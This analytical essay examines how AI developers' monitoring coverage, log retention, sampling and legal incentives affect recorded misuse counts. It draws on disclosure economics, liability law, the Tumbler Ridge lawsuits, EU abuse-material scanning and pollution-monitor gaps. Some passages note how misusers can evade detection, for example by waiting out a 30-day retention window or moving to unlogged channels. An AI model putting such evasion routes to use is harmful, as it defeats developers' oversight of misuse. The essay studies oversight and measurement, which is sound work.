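Suppose a developer finds 40 incidents in January with 10% coverage and 10 in June with 2% coverage, while traffic and sensitivity stay the same. The count falls by 75%. Dividing each count by its coverage gives estimates of 400 incidents in January and 500 in June, a rise of 25%. These estimates include only the incidents that monitoring can catch. Adjusting for 60% sensitivity raises them to 667 and 833, but the increase is still 25%.

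Ten incidents are too few to establish a rise. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, which gives a 95% range of about 285 to 545 incidents for January and 240 to 920 for June. These ranges overlap heavily. The June estimate is 1.25 times the January estimate, and the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/40 + 1/10), or about 0.35. The 95% interval for the ratio therefore extends by a factor of two in each direction, from 0.63 to 2.5, so incidents might have fallen by more than a third or risen by 150%.

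The figures do provide strong evidence against the improvement the raw counts suggest. If incidents had fallen by 75%, to about 100, the developer should have found two in June, but it found ten.

Keeping coverage at 10% would not have shown whether incidents rose. The developer would probably have found about 50 incidents in June, and the interval for the ratio would still have run from 0.82 to 1.9. The developer would have needed to examine about 35% of conversations in both months for a rise from 400 to 500 incidents to typically be distinguishable from chance.

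All of this assumes that sensitivity stayed the same. If the developer also replaced experienced reviewers with new ones, and sensitivity fell from 60% to 40%, the ten incidents found in June would imply a total of 1,250, nearly double January's 667. Conversely, a developer that raised its coverage from 2% to 10% could record four times as many incidents while the true number fell, and anyone comparing the raw counts would conclude that its system had become more dangerous.

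### Harms visible only across requests

According to ai.rud.is, several attackers used a stolen account or API key against the customer it belonged to, and Anthropic caught them only by looking across many requests. For harms like these, the formula needs another factor, the probability that an earlier request is still stored when a later one arrives.

Suppose a user sends two related requests and the gap between them follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 days. The probability that both requests fall within a retention window of *T* days is 1 − *e*^(−*T*/10), so a developer can link about 95% of such pairs with a 30-day window and about 50% with a 7-day window. Shortening the window from 30 days to 7 would reduce the expected number of recorded pairs by 47% with no change in what users do. A developer that stores nothing would record no pairs however many there were, so a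 count of zero would give no information about how many occurred.

Patterns that span more requests are much easier to miss. If monitoring needs three requests on file at once to recognise a plan, a 30-day window captures 80% of cases and a 7-day window captures 16%. If it needs five, the 30-day window captures 35% and the 7-day window less than 1%.

Sampling individual requests adds to the loss. A developer that independently examines 10% of requests will examine both requests in a pair only 1% of the time. It would do better to select 10% of accounts and examine everything they send, because it would then examine both requests 10% of the time.

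The exponential assumption might suit people who pay no attention to the retention policy, but someone who knows that the developer deletes logs after 30 days can wait 31 days. On the other hand, the result for no storage assumes that the developer keeps no scores or summaries either, and some patterns might be recognisable from those alone.

### Traffic that nobody logs

The estimates so far treat unexamined traffic as similar to examined traffic, at least within each kind of harm. *Missing data as data* (Basiri and Brunsdon, 2022) gives an example where that assumption fails. If researchers count burglaries from insurance claims, they miss burglaries of uninsured homes. The owners of these homes tend to be poorer and may also be unable to afford an alarm, so the data will contain a group of unprotected homes that burglars never seem to enter.

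Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. Data from a developer's unlogged channels could be missing in this way. Customers may ask for zero data retention because their material is sensitive, and a fraudster who knows which channels are unlogged has good reason to use one.

The most cautious response is to calculate worst-case bounds, an approach associated with the economist Charles Manski. Suppose that 40% of the 10 million conversations are unlogged. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the developer examines all of the other 6 million, misses nothing, and finds 60 incidents, or 10 per million. If none of the unlogged conversations was an incident, the overall rate is 6 per million. If all of them were, it is 400,006 per million. These bounds hold as long as the developer has measured the logged traffic correctly.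 The gap between them always equals the unlogged share, however carefully the developer examines the rest.

The upper bound is not a realistic estimate, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about conversations that nobody has seen. If the unlogged traffic is *k* times as risky as the logged traffic, the overall rate per million is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10*k*. This is 10 if *k* is 1 and 46 if *k* is 10. In the second case, there were 460 incidents, of which the developer found 60. If the developer divides those 60 incidents by all 10 million conversations, it will report 6 per million, less than a seventh of the true rate.

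The same equation shows what a developer is assuming when it has promised fewer than 30 incidents per million. The promise holds only if the unlogged traffic is less than six times as risky as the logged traffic, and the developer and its critics can debate that specific assumption.

The size of the logs gives little protection against this error. Basiri and Brunsdon define the effective sample size of a biased dataset as the size of a random sample that would be equally accurate. It is approximately *f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/*ρ*², where *f* is the share of the population in the dataset and *ρ* is the correlation between being in the dataset and the quantity of interest. In the example with *k* = 10, the correlation between being logged and being an incident is only −0.0065, because incidents are rare in both logged and unlogged traffic. Yet the 6 million logged conversations are no more accurate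 than a random sample of about 35,000 from all traffic, which would contain one or two incidents on average. Basiri and Brunsdon warn that anyone applying the rule of three to such data should also use the effective sample size.

A small random sample of the unlogged traffic would be far more useful than further work on the logs. Suppose the developer examined 50,000 of the 4 million unlogged conversations, again without missing anything, and found no incidents. By the rule of three, the rate in that traffic would be at most 60 per million, lowering the upper bound on the overall rate from 400,006 per million to 30. If the unlogged traffic were ten times as risky, the developer would expect to find about five incidents in the sample.

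## Why would a developer prefer not to know?

The developer in the last example could learn most of what it needs to know about its unlogged traffic by examining 50,000 conversations, which would cost little compared with running the assistant. But if the developer found five incidents, it would have to tell someone, fix something, or explain later why it had done neither.

### Silence as bad news

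Economic theory starts with a reason to expect developers to be open. Suppose five developers sell similar assistants, with rates of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 serious incidents per million conversations. Each developer knows its own rate and can prove it, perhaps through an audit. Customers know the five rates but not which developer has which. They would pay $100,000 a year for an assistant with no incidents, and $1,000 less for each expected incident per million conversations.

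If no developer disclosed its rate, customers would assume the average of 30 and pay each developer $70,000. The developers with rates of 10 and 20 can get $90,000 and $80,000 by proving their rates, so they disclose. The silent developers now average 40, and customers would pay them only $60,000, so the developer with a rate of 30 discloses too. The last two average 45, for which customers would pay $55,000, so the one with a rate of 40 discloses to get $60,000. Customers can then conclude that the only silent developer has the worst assistant. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of this argument in 1981, and economists call the process unravelling.

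Unravelling requires customers to know that every developer has the figure. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the process can stop early if a silent firm might have nothing to report. Suppose there are now many developers, spread evenly over the five rates, and only half have measured theirs. Those that found 10, 20 or 30 disclose. The silent group consists of the unmeasured half, averaging 30, and the two-fifths of the measured half that found 40 or 50, averaging 45. Customers who reason correctly will expect a silent developer to have a rate of

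(0.5 × 30 + 0.2 × 45) / 0.7 ≈ 34.3

and will pay it about $65,700. A developer that knows its rate is 50 gets $15,700 more by keeping quiet than by telling the truth, because customers cannot distinguish it from one that never measured.

AI developers' customers seldom know what share of conversations a developer examines, so a report of no incidents may mean that the assistant is safe or only that the developer hasn't examined it.

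### How a duty to disclose can discourage looking

The obvious remedy is to make developers publish what they know. But this changes the value of knowing.

Suppose measuring costs half of the developers $5,000 and the other half $20,000. While disclosure is voluntary, a developer that measures receives $90,000, $80,000 or $70,000 if the news is good, and can still receive $65,700 by withholding the result if it is bad. Its average revenue is about $74,300, against $65,700 if it never measures. Measuring is therefore worth about $8,600, so only the developers that can do it for $5,000 measure.

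Now suppose a law requires any developer that knows its rate to publish it. Customers can infer that a silent developer never measured, so they assume a rate of 30 and pay $70,000. A developer that measures spends $5,000 and then receives between $50,000 and $90,000, which also averages $70,000, so no developer measures. The law reduces the share of developers whose rates customers learn from 30% to zero.

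Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, reach a similar result in a more general model. Firms in their model can adjust prices to what they learn, so information keeps some value under mandatory disclosure, but less than under voluntary disclosure, and firms acquire less of it. Customers may then be better off if firms can withhold bad news, because more firms will investigate their products and more will have good news to share. Joseph Farrell and Steven Shavell had each noted in earlier work that mandatory disclosure weakens the incentive to investigate, but they had not shown that this could make society worse off.

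In 1985, Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite examined what happens when testing is free. If disclosure were voluntary, every developer in the example would measure, customers would know this, and unravelling would resume. Under a disclosure law, a developer could stay silent without customers assuming the worst, because they would believe its claim of ignorance. This case matters for AI because an automated scan of stored conversations may cost very little.

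Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, gives a reason not to regret all of the lost monitoring. He distinguishes information that can raise a thing's value from mere foreknowledge, and finds that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information. In the example, the $5,000 only buys some developers a better price at the expense of others. Monitoring a real assistant is more useful, because a developer that finds a fault can often fix it.

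The models also assume that a regulator can at least sometimes find out whether a firm has the information. Polinsky and Shavell add that if the government could perfectly regulate how much firms investigate, it should require disclosure as well. A duty to disclose discourages investigation when firms are not also effectively required to investigate.

### When policing raises liability

Legal liability can discourage monitoring even if no law requires disclosure. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, analysed companies that are liable for their employees' crimes. A company that polices its staff deters some crimes but makes the rest easier for the authorities to prove.

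A company's expected liability is the number of crimes, multiplied by the chance that prosecutors prove each one, multiplied by the fine. Suppose an unmonitored workforce commits 100 frauds a year, prosecutors prove 5% of them, and the fine for each is $1 million. The company pays $5 million. With monitoring, the workforce commits 70 frauds, but internal records help prosecutors prove 10% of them, and the company pays $7 million. Preventing 30 frauds has increased its fines by $2 million, before counting the cost of the monitoring. Its liability would fall only if monitoring cut the number of frauds below 50. Doubling the fine would double the loss from monitoring, so a higher fine could lead the company to monitor less.

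Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, compare this kind of strict liability with rules that reduce a company's liability if it runs a compliance programme or reports wrongdoing. If prosecutors in the example halved the fine for a company that monitored and reported, it would pay $3.5 million, which is $1.5 million less than if it did not monitor.

Polinsky and Shavell find that under strict liability the choice of disclosure rule does not matter, because customers who are always compensated do not care about the risk. This result assumes that a firm pays for all the harm its product does, whether or not it has investigated. AI misuse is closer to Arlen's case, in which a company pays only for the harm somebody proves, because the victim of a fake invoice will rarely know that a model wrote it, let alone which one.

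Monitoring may also deter an AI developer's users less than it deters an employer's staff. An employee who commits fraud can lose a job and a career, but a banned user may only have to open another account. If so, monitoring would produce evidence against the developer without preventing many offences. A developer can deter more of them by making its bans hard to evade.

### Manufacturers that did not test

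Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, makes a similar argument about chemicals that may cause cancer or other illness decades after exposure, concluding that it was rational for their manufacturers to choose ignorance. American courts expected victims to produce scientific research linking the product to their injury. A manufacturer that did no research could generally avoid liability, because victims and the government were unlikely to do it instead. A manufacturer that tested its product might give victims' lawyers the evidence they lacked, and even an exemplary testing programme did not reliably protect it in court.

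Wagner reports that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Toxic Ignorance* (1997) likewise found that the most basic safety facts were missing for most of the important chemicals sold in the United States. These figures fit her explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that testing costs money and nobody required it. She found no earlier attempt to determine how liability rules affect testing for delayed harms. Her account of the incentive is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much of the missing research it explains.

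Wagner distinguishes preventable uncertainty, which a firm could resolve with reasonable investment, from questions that science cannot practically answer. For example, she cites a calculation that it would take three million exposed animals and three million controls to show that a cancer risk is below one in a million. A developer can truthfully say that no affordable review would rule out a one-in-a-million harm, but that does not excuse it from looking for harms that occur once in every 500 conversations.

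She also notes that ignorance gives less protection when a harm appears immediately after exposure, or is so distinctive that victims can easily trace it to one product. For AI, a transcript on a dead user's phone is far easier to connect to the developer than a financial loss to which an assistant's bad advice may have contributed years earlier, among many other causes.

Wagner (2004) argues that regulation, like liability, can discourage actors from assessing the harm they do, because the findings may lead to more regulation. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2022) proposes that liability rules require companies to disclose what they know and to investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning.

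### Evidence from cybersecurity

After a cyberattack, a company needs to find out what happened, but a written account can help people who sue it. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed more than sixty people involved in such cases, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. They found that lawyers often tell outside investigators not to recommend improvements to the client's defences, and restrict who inside the company sees the findings. Law firms also increasingly tell investigators not to write a final report.

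Some of these practices keep facts out of written records but still let people learn them. In *Privilege Under Pressure*, the blogger Dissent (2025) summarises advice from two lawyers, who suggest saving substantive updates about a breach for phone calls where possible, since people can easily forward an email. But a company that never receives recommendations loses knowledge too, and Schwarcz and colleagues think the practices may impair its ability to learn from the attack. The avoidance can also begin before a breach. FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* quotes the study's finding that some lawyers tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring vulnerabilities.

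The interviews show that large, well-advised organisations do this, but not how often. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, see no reason to think that AI will be an exception. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes the same prediction for developers who are not legally required to document dangers. It quotes a guide for companies in which an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible design fault, and the email later implicates the company.

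### Experiments on chosen ignorance

People also avoid information when no court is involved. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked participants to choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In the baseline version, taking $6 left another person with $1, while taking $5 gave that person $5 too. Only 26% took the $6.

In a second version, the other person's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, so the $6 option might be best for both. Participants could find out which by clicking a button, at no cost. About 44% did not click. Where the payoffs were the same as in the plain version, 63% took the $6. The experiment was small, but others have repeated the design many times. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies with 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their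 choice affected someone else. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could choose whether to get the information than when they received it automatically.

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) summarises the usual explanation, which is that people avoid information that would make a preferred action harder to justify. They may be protecting their self-image as well as their reputation.

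These percentages are not a reliable guide to how companies behave, because the participants decided alone, for a few dollars, and with no risk of being sued. A company has lawyers and specialists whose job is to look for problems, and it faces the same decision repeatedly. Some of these differences would reduce avoidance. Others could increase it, because an executive who cuts a review budget is further from the victims and can tell herself that she is protecting colleagues' jobs. Still, the experiments show that many ordinary people decline free information about harm to others even when they have no legal reason to, so a developer's managers could do the same without being unusually cynical.

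### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

Monitoring and its findings can create several problems for an AI developer. Reviewers cost money, and some customers will resist having their data kept. Once a reviewer confirms a threat, the developer has to decide whether to ban the user, warn a victim or call the police, and may decide wrongly. Where the law requires developers to report what they know, the finding may also start a reporting deadline. The record of the finding remains available to anyone who later sues.

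OpenAI's experience after a mass shooting in Canada illustrates most of these disadvantages. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reports that plaintiffs allege OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier for "gun violence activity and attack planning". They also allege that the safety team recommended telling the police and that company leaders overruled it. OpenAI shut the account in June 2025 without notifying the police, and she opened another.

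OpenAI disputes parts of this account. It says it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for a police referral, and it denies that an executive named in the complaints took part in the decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

*OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits by November. The plaintiffs rely heavily on what the company knew. They claim that two employees who reviewed the account considered Van Rootselaar a credible threat. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, compares OpenAI to a psychotherapist, who under California law can have a duty to protect people a patient threatens. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist and that it had no duty to warn anyone. It also argues that the First Amendment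 protects conversations with chatbots.

The stored conversations themselves became a problem for OpenAI, which asked the court to keep them sealed. On 3 December a federal judge ordered their release on 8 December with narrow redactions, except for those about weapons and explosives. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found the company had not given compelling reasons for secrecy.

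Detection increased OpenAI's exposure. If no classifier had flagged the account, the plaintiffs could not have cited an internal warning, and Altman would not have had to apologise for the company ignoring one. But the company would probably still have been sued. The judge said a central issue was how ChatGPT replied to a user who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems, and the plaintiffs could complain of those replies whether or not anyone at OpenAI had read them. Deleting the conversations early would have protected the company more than switching off the classifier.

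OpenAI may be liable because it detected a threat and did not report it. Another developer could respond to the case by reporting threats more readily, which would mean more false alarms and users who feel watched, or by detecting less. If the court accepts that OpenAI had no duty to warn, flagging a threat will seem less risky, and developers will have less reason to detect less. OpenAI's own conduct in 2025 was not strategic ignorance, since its monitoring had detected the threat.

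### Reasons to look

Monitoring less also hurts the developer. Thieves who use stolen accounts run up bills that customers refuse to pay. Rivals can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a cheaper copy on its answers. The developer bears much of the loss in both cases and needs to examine traffic to stop either one.

Measuring also helps a developer improve its product. In the pricing example, no developer measured under a disclosure law because none could lower its incident rate. If a developer that knows its rate could instead cut it by 10 incidents per million for $2,000, its average price would rise to $80,000. A developer that can measure for $5,000 would then keep $73,000 after measuring and fixing, compared with $70,000 if it never measured, so measuring would be worthwhile even though it must publish the result.

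Ignorance does not always reduce legal liability, either. Courts can treat willful blindness as knowledge, and a failure to look can itself be negligent. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American ruling that a tugboat breached its duty of care by not having a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. A court could apply the same reasoning to a developer that declined to run an inexpensive scan.

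Kierans and colleagues also cite research with judges, attorneys and insurers in the nuclear industry, which found that thorough documentation of safety governance can significantly reduce an operator's liability and make insurance and finance easier to get. That finding may not apply fully to AI, because a nuclear operator already faces inspections and cannot plausibly claim ignorance.

Fear of a disaster should be a powerful motive to monitor, but it has limits. Kierans and colleagues describe how Japan's nuclear governance before Fukushima encouraged the "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'", even though an accident could ruin the operator. A company also cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose that monitoring would reduce the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth $1 billion to society but only $100 million to a developer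 whose total value is $10 billion. If the monitoring costs $200 million, a developer that considers only its own losses will not pay for it.

Concern for reputation can push a developer towards monitoring or away from it. Trout and colleagues mention a case that Anthropic made public in November 2025, in which it caught Chinese state-backed hackers using Claude against dozens of targets. The disclosure showed that Anthropic was monitoring its model, but also that the model could do most of the work in an espionage campaign. A developer will gain from such a disclosure only if its audience understands that rivals that report no misuse may not have looked for it.

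### Which incentive prevails

The arguments for and against monitoring apply to different harms. A developer should monitor closely when it bears the loss itself, as with stolen accounts and model copying. It should also monitor closely when a harm will become public anyway, because ignorance offers little protection and an early warning may let the developer prevent the harm. The case for monitoring is stronger still when the harm is cheap to fix.

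A developer has the least incentive to look for harm when the victims are strangers, the harm is slow or hard to trace, and the developer's logs are the only evidence. Small frauds and bad medical advice often meet these conditions. If finding harm would also create a duty to report it, and outsiders can't tell how much the developer examined, the developer is likely to be better off not knowing.

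The balance can also differ within one company. A security team gains from catching an intruder, while a lawyer may think mainly about lawsuits. The theory therefore predicts uneven monitoring more than a general refusal to monitor. A developer might have large teams pursuing hackers but few people checking whether ordinary users received dangerous advice. If that developer reported few stolen accounts and few harmful answers, the count of stolen accounts would deserve more trust.

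## Do recorded harms fall when people look less?

A developer that monitors its deployed systems less will probably record fewer harms, whether or not it intends to. Other fields have longer records than AI, and in four of them the amount of monitoring changed over time or varied from place to place.

### The European scanning gap

Many email and messaging services scan what their users send for child sexual abuse material. The usual method is hash matching, in which software reduces an image to a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of images that analysts have confirmed as abuse. Companies report what they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearing house that makes the reports available to the countries concerned.

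On 21 December 2020, EU rules on the privacy of electronic communications began to cover messaging services, with no explicit exception for scanning for child sexual abuse material. Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Roblox and Yubo publicly committed to continue scanning, but some scanning by other companies stopped. NCMEC (2022) found that, compared with the weeks before the change, EU-related reports had fallen by 46% after three weeks, 51% after six and 58% after eighteen.

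Annual reports concerning EU countries fell from 1,046,350 in 2020 to 555,831 in 2021, while those concerning the rest of the world, which serve as a comparison group, rose by 39%. If EU reports had risen at the same rate, there would have been about 1.46 million in 2021. The actual figure was 62% lower. Some months of 2021 came after EU legislators had agreed on a temporary exemption for scanning.

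NCMEC campaigned for that exemption, and it accepts that many factors may affect the numbers. The first few weeks included Christmas and New Year, but a holiday lull can't explain a fall that was deeper in late April than in early January. Some offenders may have moved to other services, but it is much less likely that offenders across the EU happened to halve their activity just as the law changed. A better test would look only at the companies that kept scanning. If abuse had halved, their EU reports should have halved too.

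However, a report does not confirm a crime. Swiss federal police said that just under 10% of the reports they received in a year were criminally relevant. After reviewing every 2020 report made available to the Swiss police, NCMEC disputed this and estimated that at least 63% of the image-based ones contained graphic abuse material. The two figures may use different definitions, but estimating how many real cases Europe missed in 2021 requires knowing what share of reports are real.

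The legal gap reopened in 2026. The temporary exemption was due to expire on 3 April, and the European Commission proposed extending it. According to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026), members rejected the proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions. Parliament had wanted a shorter extension with a narrower scope, and could not agree terms with the member states. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, reports in *EU Failure on Child Safety* (2026) that the EU restored the exemption on 31 July. It now runs until 3 April 2028. Scanning remains voluntary, and a permanent law is still under negotiation.

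The IWF warned that the 58% fall could happen again. But Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat said in April that they would keep scanning, so the second legal lapse reduced scanning less than the first. If the number of EU reports stayed steady between April and July 2026, that would be good evidence that the earlier fall happened because scanners were switched off.

IWF also states, correctly, that a fall in reports does not mean a fall in abuse. The same caution applies to its record 312,030 confirmed reports in 2025, which it cites as showing that children need protection more than ever. Some of the 7% rise from the year before could come from better searching.

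An AI developer's incident chart can have the same kind of break. If privacy rules led a developer to stop scanning in one region, recorded incidents there would drop within weeks, and anyone who knew the date of the change could compare that region with the others. Someone who saw only the worldwide total might miss the drop. In 2021, for example, EU reports halved while NCMEC's total rose by 35%.

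### An AI developer's reports to NCMEC

AI developers now report to NCMEC as well. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 reports for January to June 2026. Hash matching accounts for 12,614 of them. A classifier that looks for new abuse material, which has no hash on file, accounts for 2,018, and another 193 concern grooming, trafficking and similar dangers. These categories leave 254 reports unexplained.

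Software therefore found at least 97% of what Anthropic reported, which makes it hard to compare one half-year with the next. Suppose Anthropic had switched on the classifier for new material on 1 January 2026 and nothing else had changed. Its total for the previous half-year would have been 13,061, and the classifier alone would have raised the total by 15%. If Anthropic later switched it off, the total would fall again, and a reader might think the company had driven offenders away.

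Hash matches can also increase when uploads haven't changed, because the list of fingerprints grows as analysts confirm more images. An image that the classifier catches in spring may be on the list by autumn and count as a hash match. The categories are still more useful than the total. A rise in uploads should show up in more than one of them, so a jump in only one suggests a change in the tool.

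Anthropic says this detection covers its first-party services and material that users upload. If a large customer moved from Anthropic's own API to another company's cloud, its uploads might drop out of the count. A user who asked for help grooming a child without uploading anything could appear only among the 193. To tell whether abuse had increased from one half-year to the next, an outsider would need to know how many uploads Anthropic scanned in each, and with which tools.

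### Cleaner air on monitored days

When European companies stopped scanning, they recorded less abuse, but the abuse probably continued much as before. In other settings, people behave differently when they know someone is measuring. Air pollution provides good evidence of this because satellites can measure it on days when ground monitors are off.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for fine particles in the air, and state and local agencies run the monitors. In 1993, the EPA estimated that a site cost about $41,000 a year if it sampled daily and $21,000 if it sampled every sixth day. The EPA therefore lets many sites sample one day in six, and it has published the sampling calendar in advance.

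*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around sites that sample the air every sixth day. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent pollution had been close to the legal limit, and almost disappeared when its air had been good. Neither the working week nor the weather follows a six-day cycle, so the difference probably comes from the monitoring.

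Satellite readings are an imperfect substitute for monitor readings because they cover the whole column of air above a 10-kilometre square, and only at about 10:30 in the morning. These limitations should affect monitored and unmonitored days equally, so they are unlikely to explain the gap in pollution between them. Zou also found no gap around sites that sampled every day, and the gap at sites that sampled every sixth day disappeared after their monitors were retired.

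Evidence from retired monitors suggests that polluters emit less on monitored days instead of moving their pollution to other days. Monitoring made the air slightly cleaner one day in six, and the regulator then treated that day as typical. A 1.6% gap between monitored and unmonitored days puts the recorded average about 1.3% below the true one, and a 7% gap puts it about 6% below. The larger gap occurs in the counties where a few per cent can decide whether they pass.

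Zou also has some evidence about who was responsible. When the air is bad, local governments issue warnings that ask people to drive less and avoid other polluting activities. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, a warning was 10% more likely on a monitoring day. Officials may have been trying to protect their county's record, because a county that fails faces expensive controls. They may also have paid more attention to air quality on days when they had samples to collect.

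The gap between watched and unwatched use could be far larger for AI than the 1.6% Zou found, because a sawmill can cut only so much production for a day, while a fraudster can move all of his business to an unlogged channel. Random review is harder to evade than review on a known schedule, but only within the channels it covers.

### Monitors that stop before bad air arrives

The agencies that run pollution monitors can also miss readings. The EPA generally accepts data from a monitor that has missed up to 25% of its required samples in a quarter, and it ignores the missing days, in effect assuming the air was no worse on those days.

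In September 2013, an air-quality monitor on the roof of a Jersey City firehouse stopped collecting data for 13 days, its longest outage in a decade of service. During that time, officials closed two lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing huge traffic jams nearby. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. The monitor had stopped on 6 September, three days before the lanes closed, which makes a coincidence more plausible but doesn't prove it.

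Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, studied 21 pollution alerts that Jersey City issued between 2007 and 2014, when officials expected bad air. The city's monitor normally captured 88% of its readings, but on alert days this fell by 28 percentage points.

They then applied the test to 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. With that many tests and the usual 5% threshold, about 68 monitors would look suspicious even if every agency were honest. They therefore compared each monitor's record with what they would have seen with random alert dates, and corrected for the number of tests. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Monitors in counties already in breach of the limits were 64% more likely to be suspicious than monitors in compliant counties in the same state.

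EPA officials suggested to the researchers that agencies were taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for the pollution. Mu and colleagues reply that the monitors would then have missed the pollution peaks. Their reply is persuasive about the effect but less so about the motive, because an agency can schedule maintenance badly without meaning to hide anything. The link with counties in breach suggests that the shutdowns were strategic, but it could also arise if those counties have older or busier equipment.

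Whatever the motive, these shutdowns changed what was recorded without changing the pollution itself. The researchers used readings from other monitors within 20 miles to estimate 38.6% of the missing values. They estimate that on days when the suspicious monitors were off, fine particles would have exceeded the level of the annual limit 23% of the time and the higher daily limit 2.7% of the time.

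The EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, later examined the same problem. Its *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that fine-particle pollution was about 4% higher when daily monitors were offline, and 9% higher when monitors scheduled to run every third day were offline. About 36% of the intermittent sites had worse air when offline. Of the sites with worse air, 18% would have changed from passing to failing if the EPA had accounted for the difference. The inspectors concluded that pollution might be going unreported, but not that anyone at a particular site had acted maliciously.

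Their 4% for daily monitors is compatible with Zou's finding of no gap at daily sites, because the two studies made different comparisons. Zou compared days on the six-day calendar with days off it, and a daily monitor should be running on both. The inspectors compared days when the monitor was working with days when it was not. Heavy smoke or dust might also disable some instruments, which would produce a gap without any decision by the agency.

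Missing days of this kind could easily occur in AI monitoring. A developer might take a classifier offline to update it in the week it releases a new model. There would be a good reason for this, because the old classifier may not suit the new model's output, but the developer would lose data from the week when new problems were most likely to appear. If it then averaged the remaining weeks, its incident rate would look lower than it was. Outsiders could check whether such outages tend to coincide with releases if the developer published the dates of the outages.

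### Hospitals that look harder

A careful organisation can appear worse than a careless one because it looks for harm more. Surgical patients sometimes develop blood clots in their veins (venous thromboembolism), and doctors usually need a scan to confirm one. American hospitals' clot rates have served as a measure of quality.

Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, tested whether hospitals with higher rates of blood clots were giving worse care. HealthDay reports that they combined quality data from 2,838 hospitals with insurance claims for 954,926 surgical patients. Hospitals with higher quality scores gave preventive treatment more often, yet had higher clot rates even after adjustment for patient risk. Hospitals that scanned more also recorded more clots. Bilimoria and colleagues attribute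 this to surveillance bias, in which an organisation finds more of a problem because it searches more.

Two other explanations are possible: better hospitals may treat sicker patients, and insurance claims contain limited information about how sick a patient is. Ju, Chung and colleagues (2014) addressed this in *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates* by using clinical data and adjusting for risk in more detail. How often a hospital scanned was still the dominant influence on its clot rate, and no other hospital characteristic was significantly associated with that rate.

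Alternatively, hospitals may scan more because their patients develop more clots and so have more swollen legs to investigate. Neither study assigned hospitals to scan more or less, so this may explain some of the association. It would not easily explain why hospitals that gave more preventive treatment did worse, unless the treatment fails or they gave it because their patients were at higher risk.

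Ju and colleagues concluded that the clot rate was probably unsuitable for ranking hospitals publicly or setting their pay. A hospital could improve its score by ordering fewer scans. An AI developer would have the same incentive to look less if customers or regulators ranked companies by confirmed incidents.

The hospital data also recorded how often patients received preventive treatment, a measure that did not depend on scanning. AI developers could likewise report what they do to prevent harm, such as which requests their filters block. But hospitals know from medical trials that preventive treatment reduces clots, whereas developers may have much weaker evidence that a particular filter reduces fraud.

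More scanning can also find clots so small that they would have done no harm. Similarly, some of the extra incidents an AI developer finds by reading more closely may be minor, so counting severe cases separately would help.

### Crash reports and telemetry

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), collects crash reports from companies that make or operate vehicles with automated driving. It distinguishes automated driving systems, which do all the driving, from Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays attentive. Companies must report certain crashes if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

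NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns readers not to treat the data as representative of all crashes. Vehicles that drive themselves tend to have many sensors and send detailed records to the company. Many cars with Level 2 driver assistance record little and may transmit nothing. Because these cars usually belong to private owners, the manufacturer may learn of a crash only if an owner reports it. A company whose cars transmit detailed data automatically may therefore report more crashes than one that relies on complaints.

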